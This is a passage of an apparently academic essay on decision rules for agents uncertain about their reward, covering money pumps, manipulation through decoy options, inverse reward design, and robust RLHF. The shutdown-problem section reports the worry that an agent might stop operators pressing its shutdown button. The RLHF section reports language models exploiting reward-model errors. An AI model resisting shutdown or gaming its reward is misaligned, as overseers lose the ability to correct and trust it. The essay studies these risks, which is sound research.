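The evidence is the same in every row, but P2 comes out ahead in the last one. A commenter on Vinding's essay objects more generally that a set of distributions only separates those that fit the evidence from those that don't, so it doesn't show how much weight each part deserves. A designer who measures the parts anyway has added something very like a prior. Comparing extents also leaves out the size of gains and losses, so a policy could win by being slightly better across most of the set even if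 it is disastrous in the rest.

Vinding's own proposal uses the sizes. If one option is better under every distribution, the agent fully prefers it. Otherwise, the degree to which the agent favours option A over option B is

(midpoint of A's range − midpoint of B's range) ÷ (half the width of A's range + half the width of B's range).

For the robot, the formula favours P3 over P2 to degree 0.43, over P1 to degree 0.50 and over P5 to degree 0.67. Vinding offers it as a simple illustration of the broader idea that preferences should come in degrees and shouldn't change abruptly when the edge of the set moves slightly. In the robot's case, though, the midpoint of each policy's range is its value at θ = 0.49. The formula therefore favours the same policies as a uniform prior over θ, which the robot was trying to avoid.

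The formula has a different problem when the set has more than two corners. Adding the same prospect to both options can reverse their ranking. In Vinding's example, A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1 at the set's four corners, and B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. A's range runs from −1 to 1 and B's from −2 to 0, so the formula favours A. Adding a prospect worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both swaps their ranges, so the formula then favours B.

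Vinding replies that such reversals happen only where maximality gives no ranking, and that an agent may reasonably care about the range of total value. That is hard to accept for a reward set, because if two policies start in the same corridor, the corridor's reward adds the same amount to both, whatever the true reward is. It therefore gives the robot no reason to change what it does afterwards.

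The competition, held in August 2026, invited critiques of the argument from cluelessness. It attracted 76 essays, and Vinding's came joint second (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, have all defended versions of the argument. They saw some promise in the winning essays, but none of the essays significantly changed their minds.

### Asking a person

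Unlike Mogensen's donor, the robot can ask. The owner probably has some idea of how much speed matters compared with gentleness, whereas nobody can tell the donor how bed nets will affect the next thousand years.

Suppose the robot can ask whether θ is above some number. Asking about 0.40 is better than asking about 0.49, which halves the range, because the best policy changes at 0.40. If θ is not above 0.40, P2 is best throughout the remaining range, so its maximum regret is zero. If θ is above 0.40, P3 has a maximum regret of only 0.10. But if the robot asks about 0.49 and the answer is no, θ could be anything from 0.28 to 0.49, and the best available policy, P2, still has a maximum regret of 0.45.

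The robot can also use maximum regret to decide when to stop asking questions. If its chosen policy has a maximum regret of 0.10, learning θ exactly can gain at most 0.10, so a question isn't worth asking if its burden on the owner is greater than that.

Regan and Boutilier tested this idea in full decision processes in 2009, using the midpoint questions described earlier. To choose which state and action to ask about, they multiplied the width of each reward interval by how often the minimax regret policy, or the rival policy that causes its greatest regret, takes that action in that state. They didn't ask about actions that neither policy takes in a given state, because those rewards don't affect the current regret.

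In tests on 20 random problems, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards, the method reduced the maximum regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average. The intervals then still had 67.8% of their original total width, so the method had found a provably optimal policy while leaving most of the reward function unknown. It had usually found a nearly optimal policy within 50 questions and needed the rest to prove it. A simpler method, which always halved the widest interval, reduced the total width to 15.6% of the original but lowered regret more slowly.

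Regan and Boutilier also tried choosing questions with the worst-case value rule. These questions were less useful than regret-driven ones, even for raising the worst-case value itself, except at the very beginning. Regret-driven questions also did better in a task of dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 unknown rewards. They brought regret close to zero after about 200 questions and covered only 12% of the rewards, while questions from the worst-case value rule covered 68%.

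The users were simulated and answered every question correctly from a known reward function. Real people make mistakes and may not know the answer. Regan and Boutilier suggest treating "I'm not sure" as evidence that the reward is close to the number in the question, but this confuses being undecided with being indifferent. An owner who has never thought about how much a scratched parcel matters might say "I'm not sure" to a wide range of numbers, and the reward would wrongly be taken to be close to whichever number came up first. Leaving the interval unchanged and asking something else would be safer.

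Low regret on one menu of policies doesn't guarantee low regret on another. Suppose the owner's answer puts θ between 0.28 and 0.40, so P2 has no regret. An engineer then adds a policy worth 3.48 at θ = 0.28 and 1.80 at θ = 0.40. P2's maximum regret rises to 0.60 because the robot doesn't know where θ lies in that range, which it didn't need to know before.

The transplant study avoids this problem by estimating weights that can be reused on a new menu. Participants compare hypothetical outcomes for the whole allocation system, whether or not any current policy could produce them. The method needed about 40 questions per person, which is reasonable when the same weights will guide many future choices. Regan and Boutilier's results show that many of those questions would be unnecessary for a robot with a fixed menu. If the menu changes only occasionally, the designer can keep the reward set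 from earlier answers, recompute the maximum regret for the new menu and ask more questions only if the regret has become too large.

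## Can the agent be led into a sure loss?

A robot that chooses among permitted policies one step at a time can lose value under every reward in the set. Someone who controls the steps could try to cause such a loss. A money pump is a series of offers that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew all the offers in advance. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls a pump forcing if the agent is rationally required to go along with it at every step, and non-forcing if the agent could rationally have declined at some step.

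Decision rules also differ in whether they force a loss or only permit it. A rule forces a loss if it requires every choice that leads to the loss. It permits the loss if it allows all of those choices but leaves the agent free to avoid at least one.

### Deals that a rule requires

Schervish and colleagues call a bet favourable under a rule if the rule permits only the bet in a choice between that bet and no bet. They prove that under maximality, E-admissibility and the worst-case value rule, no finite collection of favourable bets adds up to a sure loss.

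The proof is even shorter for rewards than for probabilities. Suppose several deals together lower the robot's value under every reward in the set, and take any reward r in the set. Under r, the deals' changes in value add up to a negative number, so at least one deal lowers the robot's value. Maximality and E-admissibility permit refusing that deal, because refusing is better under r. The worst-case value rule requires refusing it, because the deal's lowest value is below zero. So none of these rules requires the robot to accept all the deals.

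The same proof works for interval dominance, because it agrees with maximality when one of two options has a constant value, as "no deal" does. The proof does not work for minimax regret. In a choice between a deal and no deal, the maximum regret of accepting is the deal's largest possible loss, and the maximum regret of refusing is the deal's largest possible gain. An agent that minimizes maximum regret therefore accepts any deal whose largest gain exceeds its largest loss, even if the deal loses under most of the rewards.

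### A loss that the rules allow

Suppose the robot has an improved version of P1, worth 0.10 more than P1 under every reward, and someone offers to swap it for P2. P2 is better at θ = 0.28 (2.88 against 1.22) and worse at θ = 0.70 (1.20 against 2.90), so interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility all permit the swap. The same person then offers to swap P2 for plain P1, and the rules permit that too. If the robot accepts both offers, it loses 0.10 whatever the owner wants, although no rule required either swap.

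The loss can be much larger. The rules permit the robot to pay as much as 1.76 to swap P1 for P2, because P2 is ahead by that much at θ = 0.28, and then to pay another 1.60 to swap back. The robot can therefore lose 3.36 in one round trip, and the rules would permit it to make another immediately.

Gustafsson doubts that non-forcing pumps could be used to exploit anyone, because the agent might stop halfway, and the exploiter would then have merely traded one thing for another. But Gustafsson also constructs a forcing pump for agents with incomplete preferences. In the version adapted to the robot, the robot starts with P1 and receives up to four offers. The series ends if it accepts any of them.

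1. Keep P1 and pay 0.10.
2. Keep P1 and pay 0.20.
3. Swap P1 for P2 at no charge.
4. Swap P1 for P2 and pay 0.10.

The robot reasons backwards. At the fourth offer, neither option beats the other, so it might choose either. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with P2 minus 0.10, and could not lead to anything that beats P2, so a cautious robot accepts it. At the second offer, the robot then chooses between P1 minus 0.20 and P2, and again might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with P1 minus 0.20, and could not lead to anything that beats P1 minus 0.10. So the robot pays 0.10 at the start, although it could have kept P1 for free by refusing every offer.

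This argument relies on the consequentialist principle mentioned earlier, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, that only the options still ahead should affect what the agent does next. A robot that remembers which plans its rule permitted at the start, and keeps to one of them, violates the principle and avoids the loss. It follows a plan that ends with P1 or P2 free of charge, because no available plan beats those.

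### Elga's two offers

Elga argues for exact probabilities using an example in which an agent passes up a sure gain. The example has two bets on a hypothesis. Bet A loses 10 if the hypothesis is true and wins 15 if it is false, while bet B wins 15 if it is true and loses 10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to win 5.

To turn these bets into offers to the robot, let offer A lower its value by 10 under the speed reward r1 and raise it by 15 under the gentleness reward r2. Offer B does the opposite. The two ends of the robot's reward set then serve as the two candidate rewards:

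| Plan | Change in value at θ = 0.28 | Change in value at θ = 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept A only | 8 | −2.5 |
| Accept B only | −3 | 7.5 |
| Accept both | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |

Elga's argument, restated for rewards, has four premises:

1. The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about total value, and learns nothing about the reward between them.
2. A perfectly rational agent in this position accepts at least one offer, since refusing both is worse than accepting both under every reward.
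3. Anyone who thinks a rational agent can leave the reward open must explain how the reward set limits its choices.
4. No acceptable explanation rules out refusing both offers.

Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent is never undecided in this way. An agent with an exact θ has no difficulty with the second premise. A is worth accepting if θ is below 0.6 and B is worth accepting if θ is above 0.4, so at least one of the two bets is always worth accepting.

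Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. When applied to each offer alone, maximality and E-admissibility permit the robot to refuse both. Levi accepts this result and denies that a rational agent must choose as if the same probability distribution applied to both bets. Elga finds it absurd but admits he has no further argument for the second premise.

Elga then considers stricter rules. Under one, the agent acts on the midpoint of its range. The robot would act as if θ were 0.49 and accept both offers, but then it might as well have started with the single value 0.49. Under another, the agent narrows its range after each choice. A robot that refused A would conclude that θ was at least 0.6 and would have to accept B, even though its own refusal is not evidence about what its owner wants.

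The remaining rules judge plans or sequences of choices, and forbid the robot to refuse B once it has refused A. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money and might be offered bet B either alone or after refusing bet A. The consequences of accepting B are the same in both situations, as are the consequences of refusing it, so Elga argues that rationality can't require her to accept B in one and leave the choice open in the other. A rule against breaking plans needs some further reason to be plausible.

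One reply is that an agent that knows about both offers faces a single choice among the four plans in the table. Maximality then rules out "refuse both" and permits the other three. Elga would answer that a robot that planned to accept only B still needs a reason to accept B once it has refused A. This problem is difficult for a person like Sally but easier for a designer, who chooses one program to cover both offers. A program that might refuse both is a bad choice at the outset, even if each refusal looks harmless by itself.

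### Looking ahead

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. Several philosophers noticed that the worst-case value rule passes Elga's test if the agent looks ahead. If the robot accepts A, accepting B guarantees it 5, while refusing B could leave it with −2.5, so it accepts B. If it refuses A, accepting B could cost it 3, so it refuses B. At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between 5 and 0, and it accepts A. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that this rule escapes the argument.

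An agent using minimax regret passes without looking ahead. It accepts A because A's largest gain, 8, exceeds its largest loss, 2.5, and it accepts B for the same reason. It always accepts at least one of two offers that add up to a gain under every reward. If it refuses A, then A's largest loss is at least as big as its largest gain. Because B more than offsets A under every reward, B's largest gain must then exceed its largest loss, so the agent accepts B.

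Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves the result for the worst-case value rule under explicit conditions. The agent must be certain that it will choose rationally at the second step, that its view of the hypothesis won't change, and that it will remember its first choice. It must also know its own set of probabilities. Chandler shows that under the same conditions E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance still permit the agent to refuse both bets. (The worked example names the wrong one of its two distributions as the one that favours refusing the first bet. The other one does favour it, so the conclusion stands.)

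These three rules fail because they leave the second choice open, so the robot can't foresee what it will choose. If the robot's decision about B won't depend on what it does now, refusing A is better by 2.5 at θ = 0.70. Once it has refused A, refusing B is better by 3 at θ = 0.28.

In conceding the point, Elga reminded readers that an agent using the worst-case value rule can pay to avoid information. In the earlier delivery example, a seller could exploit this by charging the robot 0.09 to commit to its plan before it sees the coin. The robot could have carried out the same plan for free, so it suffers a forced expected loss of 0.09 under every reward. The proof by Schervish and colleagues doesn't exclude this, because it compares each bet with no bet and ignores later choices.

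Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects to the reply from looking ahead. Suppose someone glimpses a jar of sweets and can win it by correctly saying whether it holds at least 150. They might answer on a whim, and could easily have answered differently on the same evidence. Mahtani argues that people without exact probabilities typically bet like this too, so they can't predict what they will do about the second bet. The reply requires that they can.

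This leads to a stronger version of Elga's challenge. An adequate rule must allow unstable choices about single bets, yet still make it irrational to refuse both bets in the pair. The worst-case value rule fails because it fixes every choice. Mahtani thinks rules about plans and sequences can meet both demands if their defenders can answer Elga's objections.

For a robot, the force of this objection depends on how its software chooses among permitted options. If the program breaks ties in a fixed way, a designer can predict the second choice by running the code. If it picks at random, looking ahead won't help much, and the robot needs a plan.

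### A cycle under minimax regret

A robot that uses minimax regret can be led into a sure loss if it judges swaps one at a time. Suppose three policies have the values x = (0, 1, 3), y = (3, 0, 1) and z = (1, 3, 0) under three candidate rewards.

| Swap | Change under the three rewards | Maximum regret if the robot refuses | Maximum regret if it accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x for y | 3, −1, −2 | 3 | 2 |
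| y for z | −2, 3, −1 | 3 | 2 |
| z for x | −1, −2, 3 | 3 | 2 |

The rule requires all three swaps, which bring the robot back to x. It would still require them if each carried a fee slightly below 0.50, because a fee lowers the regret of refusing and raises the regret of accepting by the same amount. With a fee of 0.40 per swap, the robot loses 1.20 per circuit under every reward, and it will repeat the circuit as long as the offers continue.

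This can't happen with the delivery robot's original reward set, because that set has only two corners. In a choice between two policies, minimax regret then picks the one with the larger total value over both corners, and a ranking by totals can't form a cycle.

Looking ahead stops the simplest version of the pump. If the robot knows that it will receive exactly these three offers, it foresees that accepting the second would lead it back to x with more fees to pay. It prefers y, so it accepts the first offer and refuses the second. But Gustafsson describes another pump that defeats foresight whenever pairwise preferences form a cycle. For this example, the robot starts with x and receives up to three offers, and accepting one ends the series:

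1. Keep x and pay 0.40.
2. Swap x for z.
3. Swap x for y.

At the third offer, the robot would choose y over x. The second offer is therefore a choice between z and y, and the robot would choose z. The first is then a choice between x minus 0.40 and z. Using minimax regret, the robot chooses x minus 0.40, so it gives up 0.40 to keep a policy it could have had for free.

Choosing a whole plan at the start prevents this loss. Paying to keep x is worse than keeping x for free under every reward, so it has a higher maximum regret and minimax regret never selects it. Using a fixed benchmark also prevents the loss. If the robot always measures regret against the best of x, y and z, which is worth 3 under each reward, all three policies have a maximum regret of 3, so no swap is worth a fee.

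A robot that can randomise once, at the start, does better still. It picks each policy with probability 1/3, which gives an average value of 4/3 under every reward and a maximum regret of 5/3.

If the robot randomises afresh at every offer, however, it can be turned into a money pump with only two policies. Suppose someone repeatedly offers to swap P1 for P2, or P2 for P1, for a fee of 0.80. Without randomising, neither minimax regret nor the worst-case value rule would accept. With randomising, minimax regret accepts with probability 29% when the robot holds P1 and 24% when it holds P2. The worst-case value rule accepts with probability 50% either way, because an even chance of each policy gives the best guarantee. The robot therefore pays an average of about 0.21 per offer under minimax regret and 0.40 under the worst-case value rule. Its total fees will eventually exceed 1.76, the most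 that P1 and P2 can differ. To avoid this, the robot has to randomise once and keep to the result.

### Do capable agents end up with complete preferences?

The dispute over money pumps matters in practice for AI safety because some researchers want to build agents with incomplete preferences. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proposes training agents to have no preference between any two courses of events in which they shut down at different times. Such an agent would not give up anything to prevent or cause its own shutdown.

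A useful agent with complete preferences can't have this property. Suppose it would rather earn $2 than $1 before a late shutdown. If it is indifferent between an early shutdown and the $1 outcome, then it prefers the $2 outcome to the early shutdown, and so has a reason to delay shutdown. Thornley's agent would instead be undecided between the early shutdown and either late one.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that agents have an incentive to remove such gaps. In their example, John and David share a pizza and trade it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom. But John vetoes a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. They would do better to sign a contract under which each gives up a veto with some probability. With the right probabilities, they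 end up with pepperoni more often, mushroom less often, and anchovy as often as before. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences are stable only if a utility function can represent them.

The same thing could happen in a fleet of delivery robots that swap policies only when the new one is better under every reward. Some robots run P1 and refuse P2, while others run P2 and refuse an improved version of P1. If equal numbers of robots made each swap, as many would run P2 as before, but fewer would run the original P1 and more would run the improved version.

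Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several weak points in their argument. Their traders, John and David, ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. The two must also agree about which offers are likely.

Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that the argument assumes a particular way of choosing. A robot that knows it will be offered the improved P1 later can accept P2 to reach it. To avoid losses, it can also refuse anything worse than an option it has already given up. A robot that gave up the improved P1 for P2 would refuse plain P1. If its preferences are transitive and it knows the offers in advance, this policy never requires it to choose against its preferences.

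Completing the preferences may not help an agent that can't look ahead, either. Suppose the robot must choose between P1 and P2, and exactly one of them leads to an improved version of the other. If each is equally likely to be the one that does, the robot has a 50% chance of missing the improvement. A fixed preference for P1 or for P2 doesn't change that chance.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops this reply into a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable from there on, and rules out any that another such plan strictly beat earlier. For a reward set, this has the same effect as the earlier remedy of remembering which plans were maximal at the start. Petersen proves several results about it:

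- If the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, and outcomes are certain, nobody can force it into a loss, even if it considers only one choice at a time.
- If the agent replans at each step using the rule, it never follows a plan that another available plan strictly beats. When outcomes are uncertain, this requires that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
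- If the agent works backwards from its predicted later choices and uses the rule, it gets the same protection without that condition on probabilities.

These results are consistent with Gustafsson's forcing pump for incomplete preferences. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent's choices depend on plans that are no longer available, which decision-tree separability forbids.

In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. If the plan involves keeping the shutdown button unpressed, the agent might stop its operators from pressing it.

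Petersen replies that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the water. We can then predict where it will end up, but it might have chosen the hay, and might choose it next time. The important point for the shutdown proposal is that an agent with several permissible plans doesn't mind which it follows, so it has no reason to give anything up to switch between them. Petersen agrees that this alone doesn't make an agent safe to shut down, and relies on the further requirements in Thornley's proposal.

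Surprises are harder to handle, because an agent can't plan for options it never considered. Petersen shows that if a surprise brings no new outcomes, the agent's choice stays as open as it was. If new outcomes do appear, some choices can close. But suppose the outcomes can be sorted into groups so that the agent can compare any two in the same group and no two from different groups. Then at least as many outcomes remain open as there are groups. The proof also assumes that no chance events occur.

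The policies on the robot's shortlist form four groups (P1 with P6, P5 with P4, P2 alone and P3 alone), so at least four outcomes stay open. But suppose the robot unexpectedly gets a version of P1 that is worth 2 more under every reward. This version beats both P1 and P2, but the robot still can't compare P1 and P2 with each other, so the grouping no longer exists and the limit doesn't apply. The same problem arises for any bounded reward set, since a large enough improvement settles any comparison. Thornley's agent fits Petersen's assumption better, because no improvement would make it prefer one shutdown time to another.

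It is also hard to tell from behaviour whether an agent's preferences are incomplete. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, tested for this in an experiment on choice under uncertainty. They worked out which choices broad classes of complete preferences could produce, and treated any other choice as a sign that the person couldn't rank the options. When choices didn't fit expected utility, flexible models of complete preferences often couldn't explain them either.

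Halevy and colleagues trace deliberate randomising to three sources: indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. Thornley's training method gives agents less reward for repeatedly choosing the same shutdown time, so that they learn to choose among shutdown times at random. A designer would still need to check why a trained agent randomises, and could find out whether it is merely indifferent by slightly improving one option, as with P1 and P2 earlier.

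### Controlling the menu and the order of offers

An adversary may profit without running a money pump at all, by influencing which policies the robot compares. Under minimax regret, adding or removing a single policy is enough to make the robot run any of the four maximal policies on its shortlist:

| Change to the shortlist | Minimax regret picks |
| --- | --- |
| None | P5 |
| Remove P2 | P3 |
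| Add a policy worth 4.00 at θ = 0.28 and 0 at θ = 0.70 | P2 |
| Add a policy worth 0 at θ = 0.28 and 4.60 at θ = 0.70 | P1 |

The robot never runs either of the added policies. A supplier who profits when the robot runs P1 could therefore offer it a decoy that is excellent for speed and terrible for gentleness. If the owner cares mostly about gentleness, switching from P5 to P1 could lower the reward by 1.23.

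The order of offers can matter as much as the menu. Suppose the robot uses minimax regret to choose between two of the policies x, y and z, then to choose between the winner and the third. The third policy always wins, so an adversary can get the robot to choose any of the three by offering it last.

The worst-case value rule is harder to manipulate in these ways because it scores each policy independently of the others. A decoy policy that the robot never runs can't change the choice, and neither can the order of comparison.

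Under maximality and E-admissibility, an adversary does best to exploit how the robot picks among permitted policies. If the robot keeps its current policy by default, the adversary only has to control which policy it starts with. If the robot picks at random, the adversary can profit from repeated offers even though no single swap is compulsory. Both rules permit swaps between P1 and P2 for a fee of 1.50, so a robot that accepts half of these offers pays 0.75 per offer on average. Gustafsson's doubt about non-forcing pumps is reasonable for a single round of offers, but less reassuring for software that might receive thousands.

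A robot can protect itself by recording every option it gives up, including any fees, and refusing whatever is worse than one of them under every reward in the set. This rule prevents money pumps even if the robot doesn't know which offers are coming. The rule can't prevent missed gains when an adversary hides a later offer, but complete preferences wouldn't prevent those either.

The record has to cover everything the owner runs. Suppose one robot has P1 and another has P2, and each pays 1.50 to swap to the other's policy. Neither has accepted anything worse than what it gave up, so neither record shows a problem. But the owner still has one robot running P1 and one running P2, and has lost 3.00 under every reward.

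## How cautious is each rule? Worked cases and experiments

An agent that nobody can exploit may still take too many risks, or too few. For an agent with an uncertain reward, caution can mean at least three things:

- guaranteeing a high worst-case value
- limiting the loss against the best policy the agent could have chosen
- doing no worse than a baseline, such as inaction or a human demonstrator, whichever reward is correct.

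These can conflict. Suppose an agent has two candidate rewards and three policies, one of which copies a demonstrator.

| Policy | Value under reward 1 | Value under reward 2 | Lowest value | Maximum regret | Largest shortfall against the demonstrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the demonstrator | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Steady | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Bold | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The worst-case value rule picks the steady policy, minimax regret picks the bold one, and only copying is sure to do as well as the demonstrator. Interval dominance and maximality permit all three. E-admissibility rules out copying if the reward set includes weighted averages of the two rewards. Copying does at least as well as the steady policy only if reward 1 has a weight of at least 0.25, and at least as well as the bold policy only if that weight is at most 0.2, so no weight makes copying best.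 If the designer had assumed that the demonstrator was optimal, E-admissibility would not rule out copying, because the set would contain only rewards that make copying best.

### Doing nothing or taking a chance

Suppose an agent can do nothing, which is worth 0 under both candidate rewards, or act, which is worth 10 under one and −1 under the other. Under the worst-case value rule, the agent does nothing, because acting could be worth −1. Under minimax regret, it acts, because its maximum regret is 1 if it acts and 10 if it does nothing. The other three rules permit either option.

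If the possible harm is 9 instead of 1, an agent using minimax regret still acts, because 9 is less than the possible gain of 10. The rule treats missing a gain of 10 as being as bad as causing a harm of 10. With two options and two candidate rewards, this is the same as giving each reward a probability of one half, although the evidence supplied no probabilities.

Randomising reduces the risk but never removes it. If the possible harm is L, the minimax regret policy acts with probability 10/(10 + L), which is 91% for a harm of 1, 53% for a harm of 9 and 1% for a harm of 990. The expected harm stays below 10 however large L is, but that will not satisfy an owner who finds some harms unacceptable even at low probability.

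The worst-case value rule has the opposite fault. It would turn down a possible gain of a million to avoid a possible loss of 0.01. But if the agent could also do something worth 0.1 under both rewards, the rule would choose that over doing nothing.

Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility set no limit on harm. They permit acting whether the possible loss is 1 or a million, and doing nothing however large the possible gain. How cautiously an agent behaves under one of these rules therefore depends on how it chooses among the permitted options.

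A designer can also combine two kinds of caution, for example by excluding any act that could be more than 5 worse than inaction and then minimising regret. This permits the act that could lose 1 and excludes the one that could lose 9. But the designer has to apply the limit to each act, not to the average over a random choice. Acting 53% of the time with a possible harm of 9 has an expected loss of 4.74, which is below 5, so a limit on the average would change nothing.

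### Worst-case planning and its reference point

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) tests worst-case planning on a robot that encounters lava, which its designer never considered. The designer wrote a reward for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive across the lava.

Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the training environment. That environment had no lava, so any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour, and the robot can't infer anything about how bad lava is. The method computes a probability distribution over the true reward weights, samples weights from it, and chooses the path with the highest value under the worst sampled weights.

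The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot using this method entered lava less often than the robot that took the reward literally. It did so even when it had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

The researchers measured only the proportion of runs that touched lava. A robot that never moved would have scored perfectly, so the experiment doesn't show how much reward the robot gave up by being cautious. They acknowledge that a risk-averse planner also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold.

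*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, a 2023 follow-up, got its best results by subtracting the variance of a plan's reward from its expected reward. The resulting planner chose more predictable actions, but while the reward was still uncertain, it took very safe routes that earned much less reward.

Worst-case planning also needs a common zero point, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured each reward relative to a reference. They tried three:

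- **The starting state.** The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure of the reward, so this works like a baseline of inaction.
- **Average behaviour in training.** The robot tends to repeat what it would have done in training.
- **All possible paths.** The method subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exponentiated rewards over every path. This is a smooth approximation to the reward of the best path, so the planner roughly minimises maximum regret.

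The reference based on training worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, and expect the best reference to depend on the situation. The comparison was preliminary and used only one kind of environment, so it is weak evidence against regret.

They also found that the robot avoided lava more reliably if it assumed the worst sampled reward separately at each step. As we saw with repeated deliveries, this assumption can be needlessly pessimistic. It probably helped here because the sample was limited. For the robot to avoid every dangerous terrain, taking the worst case over a whole path requires a single sampled reward that is low on all of them, whereas taking it step by step requires only one low sample for each terrain. A better sample might remove the advantage.

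### Doing at least as well as a demonstrator

The reference can also come from an expert demonstrator. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat learning from an expert as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the reward. The learner looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed lead over the expert. This is the earlier maximality test applied to the expert's policy. Apart from errors in estimating the expert's behaviour, the solution does at least as well as the expert under every reward in the set, and it does strictly better under every reward exactly when the expert's policy is not maximal among all available policies, including randomised ones.

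In the table of three policies, the solution is to run the bold policy with probability 4/9 and the steady one with probability 5/9. This mixture is worth 5.11 under reward 1 and 1.11 under reward 2, beating the demonstrator by 0.11 under both rewards.

Syed and Schapire assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their algorithm starts with some weights, plans a policy for them, then moves weight towards the features on which the learner compares worst with the expert. It repeats this many times and mixes the resulting policies. They tested it on a toy video game. The algorithm also works without an expert, in which case it follows the worst-case value rule.

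Requiring the learner to do at least as well as the demonstrator under every reward gives very little protection if the demonstrator is a poor driver. A good demonstrator also limits what the learner can try. The bold policy could earn 4 more than the demonstrator, but a strict baseline excludes it because it could earn 1 less.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) relaxes the baseline for agents that have probabilities over rewards. Instead of the single worst case, it considers the average result over a chosen worst fraction of cases, and it can apply this either to a policy's value or to its lead over the demonstrator. The paper calls the second version "baseline regret", although it compares the policy with the demonstrator, not with the best available policy. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains how such an agent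 can outperform its demonstrator. The agent imitates the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain, and departs from the demonstration where it is confident that some states are good or bad.

### Regret and worst-case value in training a language model

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. After a while, the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so that the scores keep rising while the true quality of the responses falls.

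Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare two ways of guarding against this. For each prompt, the reward set contains every list of scores whose absolute differences from the learned scores sum to at most δ. One method maximises the worst-case value over this set, and the other minimises the maximum regret over it.

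Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with learned scores of 1.0 and 0.6, and δ is 1.

| Probability of each response | Lowest average score | Maximum regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The worst-case value rule gives each response a probability of 50%, while minimax regret gives the first response 70% and the second 30%. A policy's lowest possible average score is its average learned score minus δ times the largest probability it gives to any one response. This penalty is the same whichever response gets that probability, so the worst-case value rule chooses an even split for every δ above 0.4. Minimax regret makes more use of the learned ranking, and would give the first response a probability of 90% if δ were 0.5.

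Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, even if it misjudges how much better one is, the regret method's average true reward is at least as high as the worst-case method's. If the true scores are 1.0 and 0.6, for example, the regret method's 70% policy earns 0.88 and the worst-case method's even split earns 0.80. If the true scores are the other way round, the 70% policy earns only 0.72, while the even split still earns 0.80.

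The experiments tested the methods on a model with half a billion parameters. One reward model provided the training scores, and a larger one, which was not used in training, scored the results. The two agreed on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives each method's best average improvement over the initial model during training, as scored by the larger reward model and averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Best improvement |
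| --- | --- |
| Minimax regret, full version | 1.43 |
| Ordinary training (GRPO) | 1.27 |
| Ordinary training (PPO) | 1.20 |
| Minimax regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Several reward models, minus their disagreement | 1.00 |
| Penalty for moving into unfamiliar responses | 0.96 |
| Several reward models, averaged | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

In practice, the regret methods add a bonus to high-scoring responses that the model rarely produces. The simpler version gives the whole bonus to one sampled response. The full version spreads it over several responses and increases δ as the model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model becomes less reliable farther away.

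The gap between 1.43 and 0.79 is good evidence that worst-case value was too pessimistic here, since both methods had the same information about δ. The evidence that minimax regret beats ordinary training is weaker, because the simpler version did worse than both forms of ordinary training. The result therefore depends on the details of the bonus and δ as well as on the rule.

The judge was also another reward model, not a group of people. The table reports the best point in each run, but a developer without a reliable judge wouldn't know when to stop. A cautious method with a lower peak could be preferable if its quality declined more slowly afterwards.

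Pessimism had disappointing results with several reward models, known as an ensemble. Subtracting the models' disagreement worked slightly better than averaging, but both methods did worse than ordinary training with one reward model. Neither used the lowest score in the ensemble, which would have been the worst-case value rule. Measuring disagreement also can't detect a mistake that all the reward models share. The true reward then lies outside the reward set, and none of the rules protects against that.

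### Pessimism when choosing among finished responses

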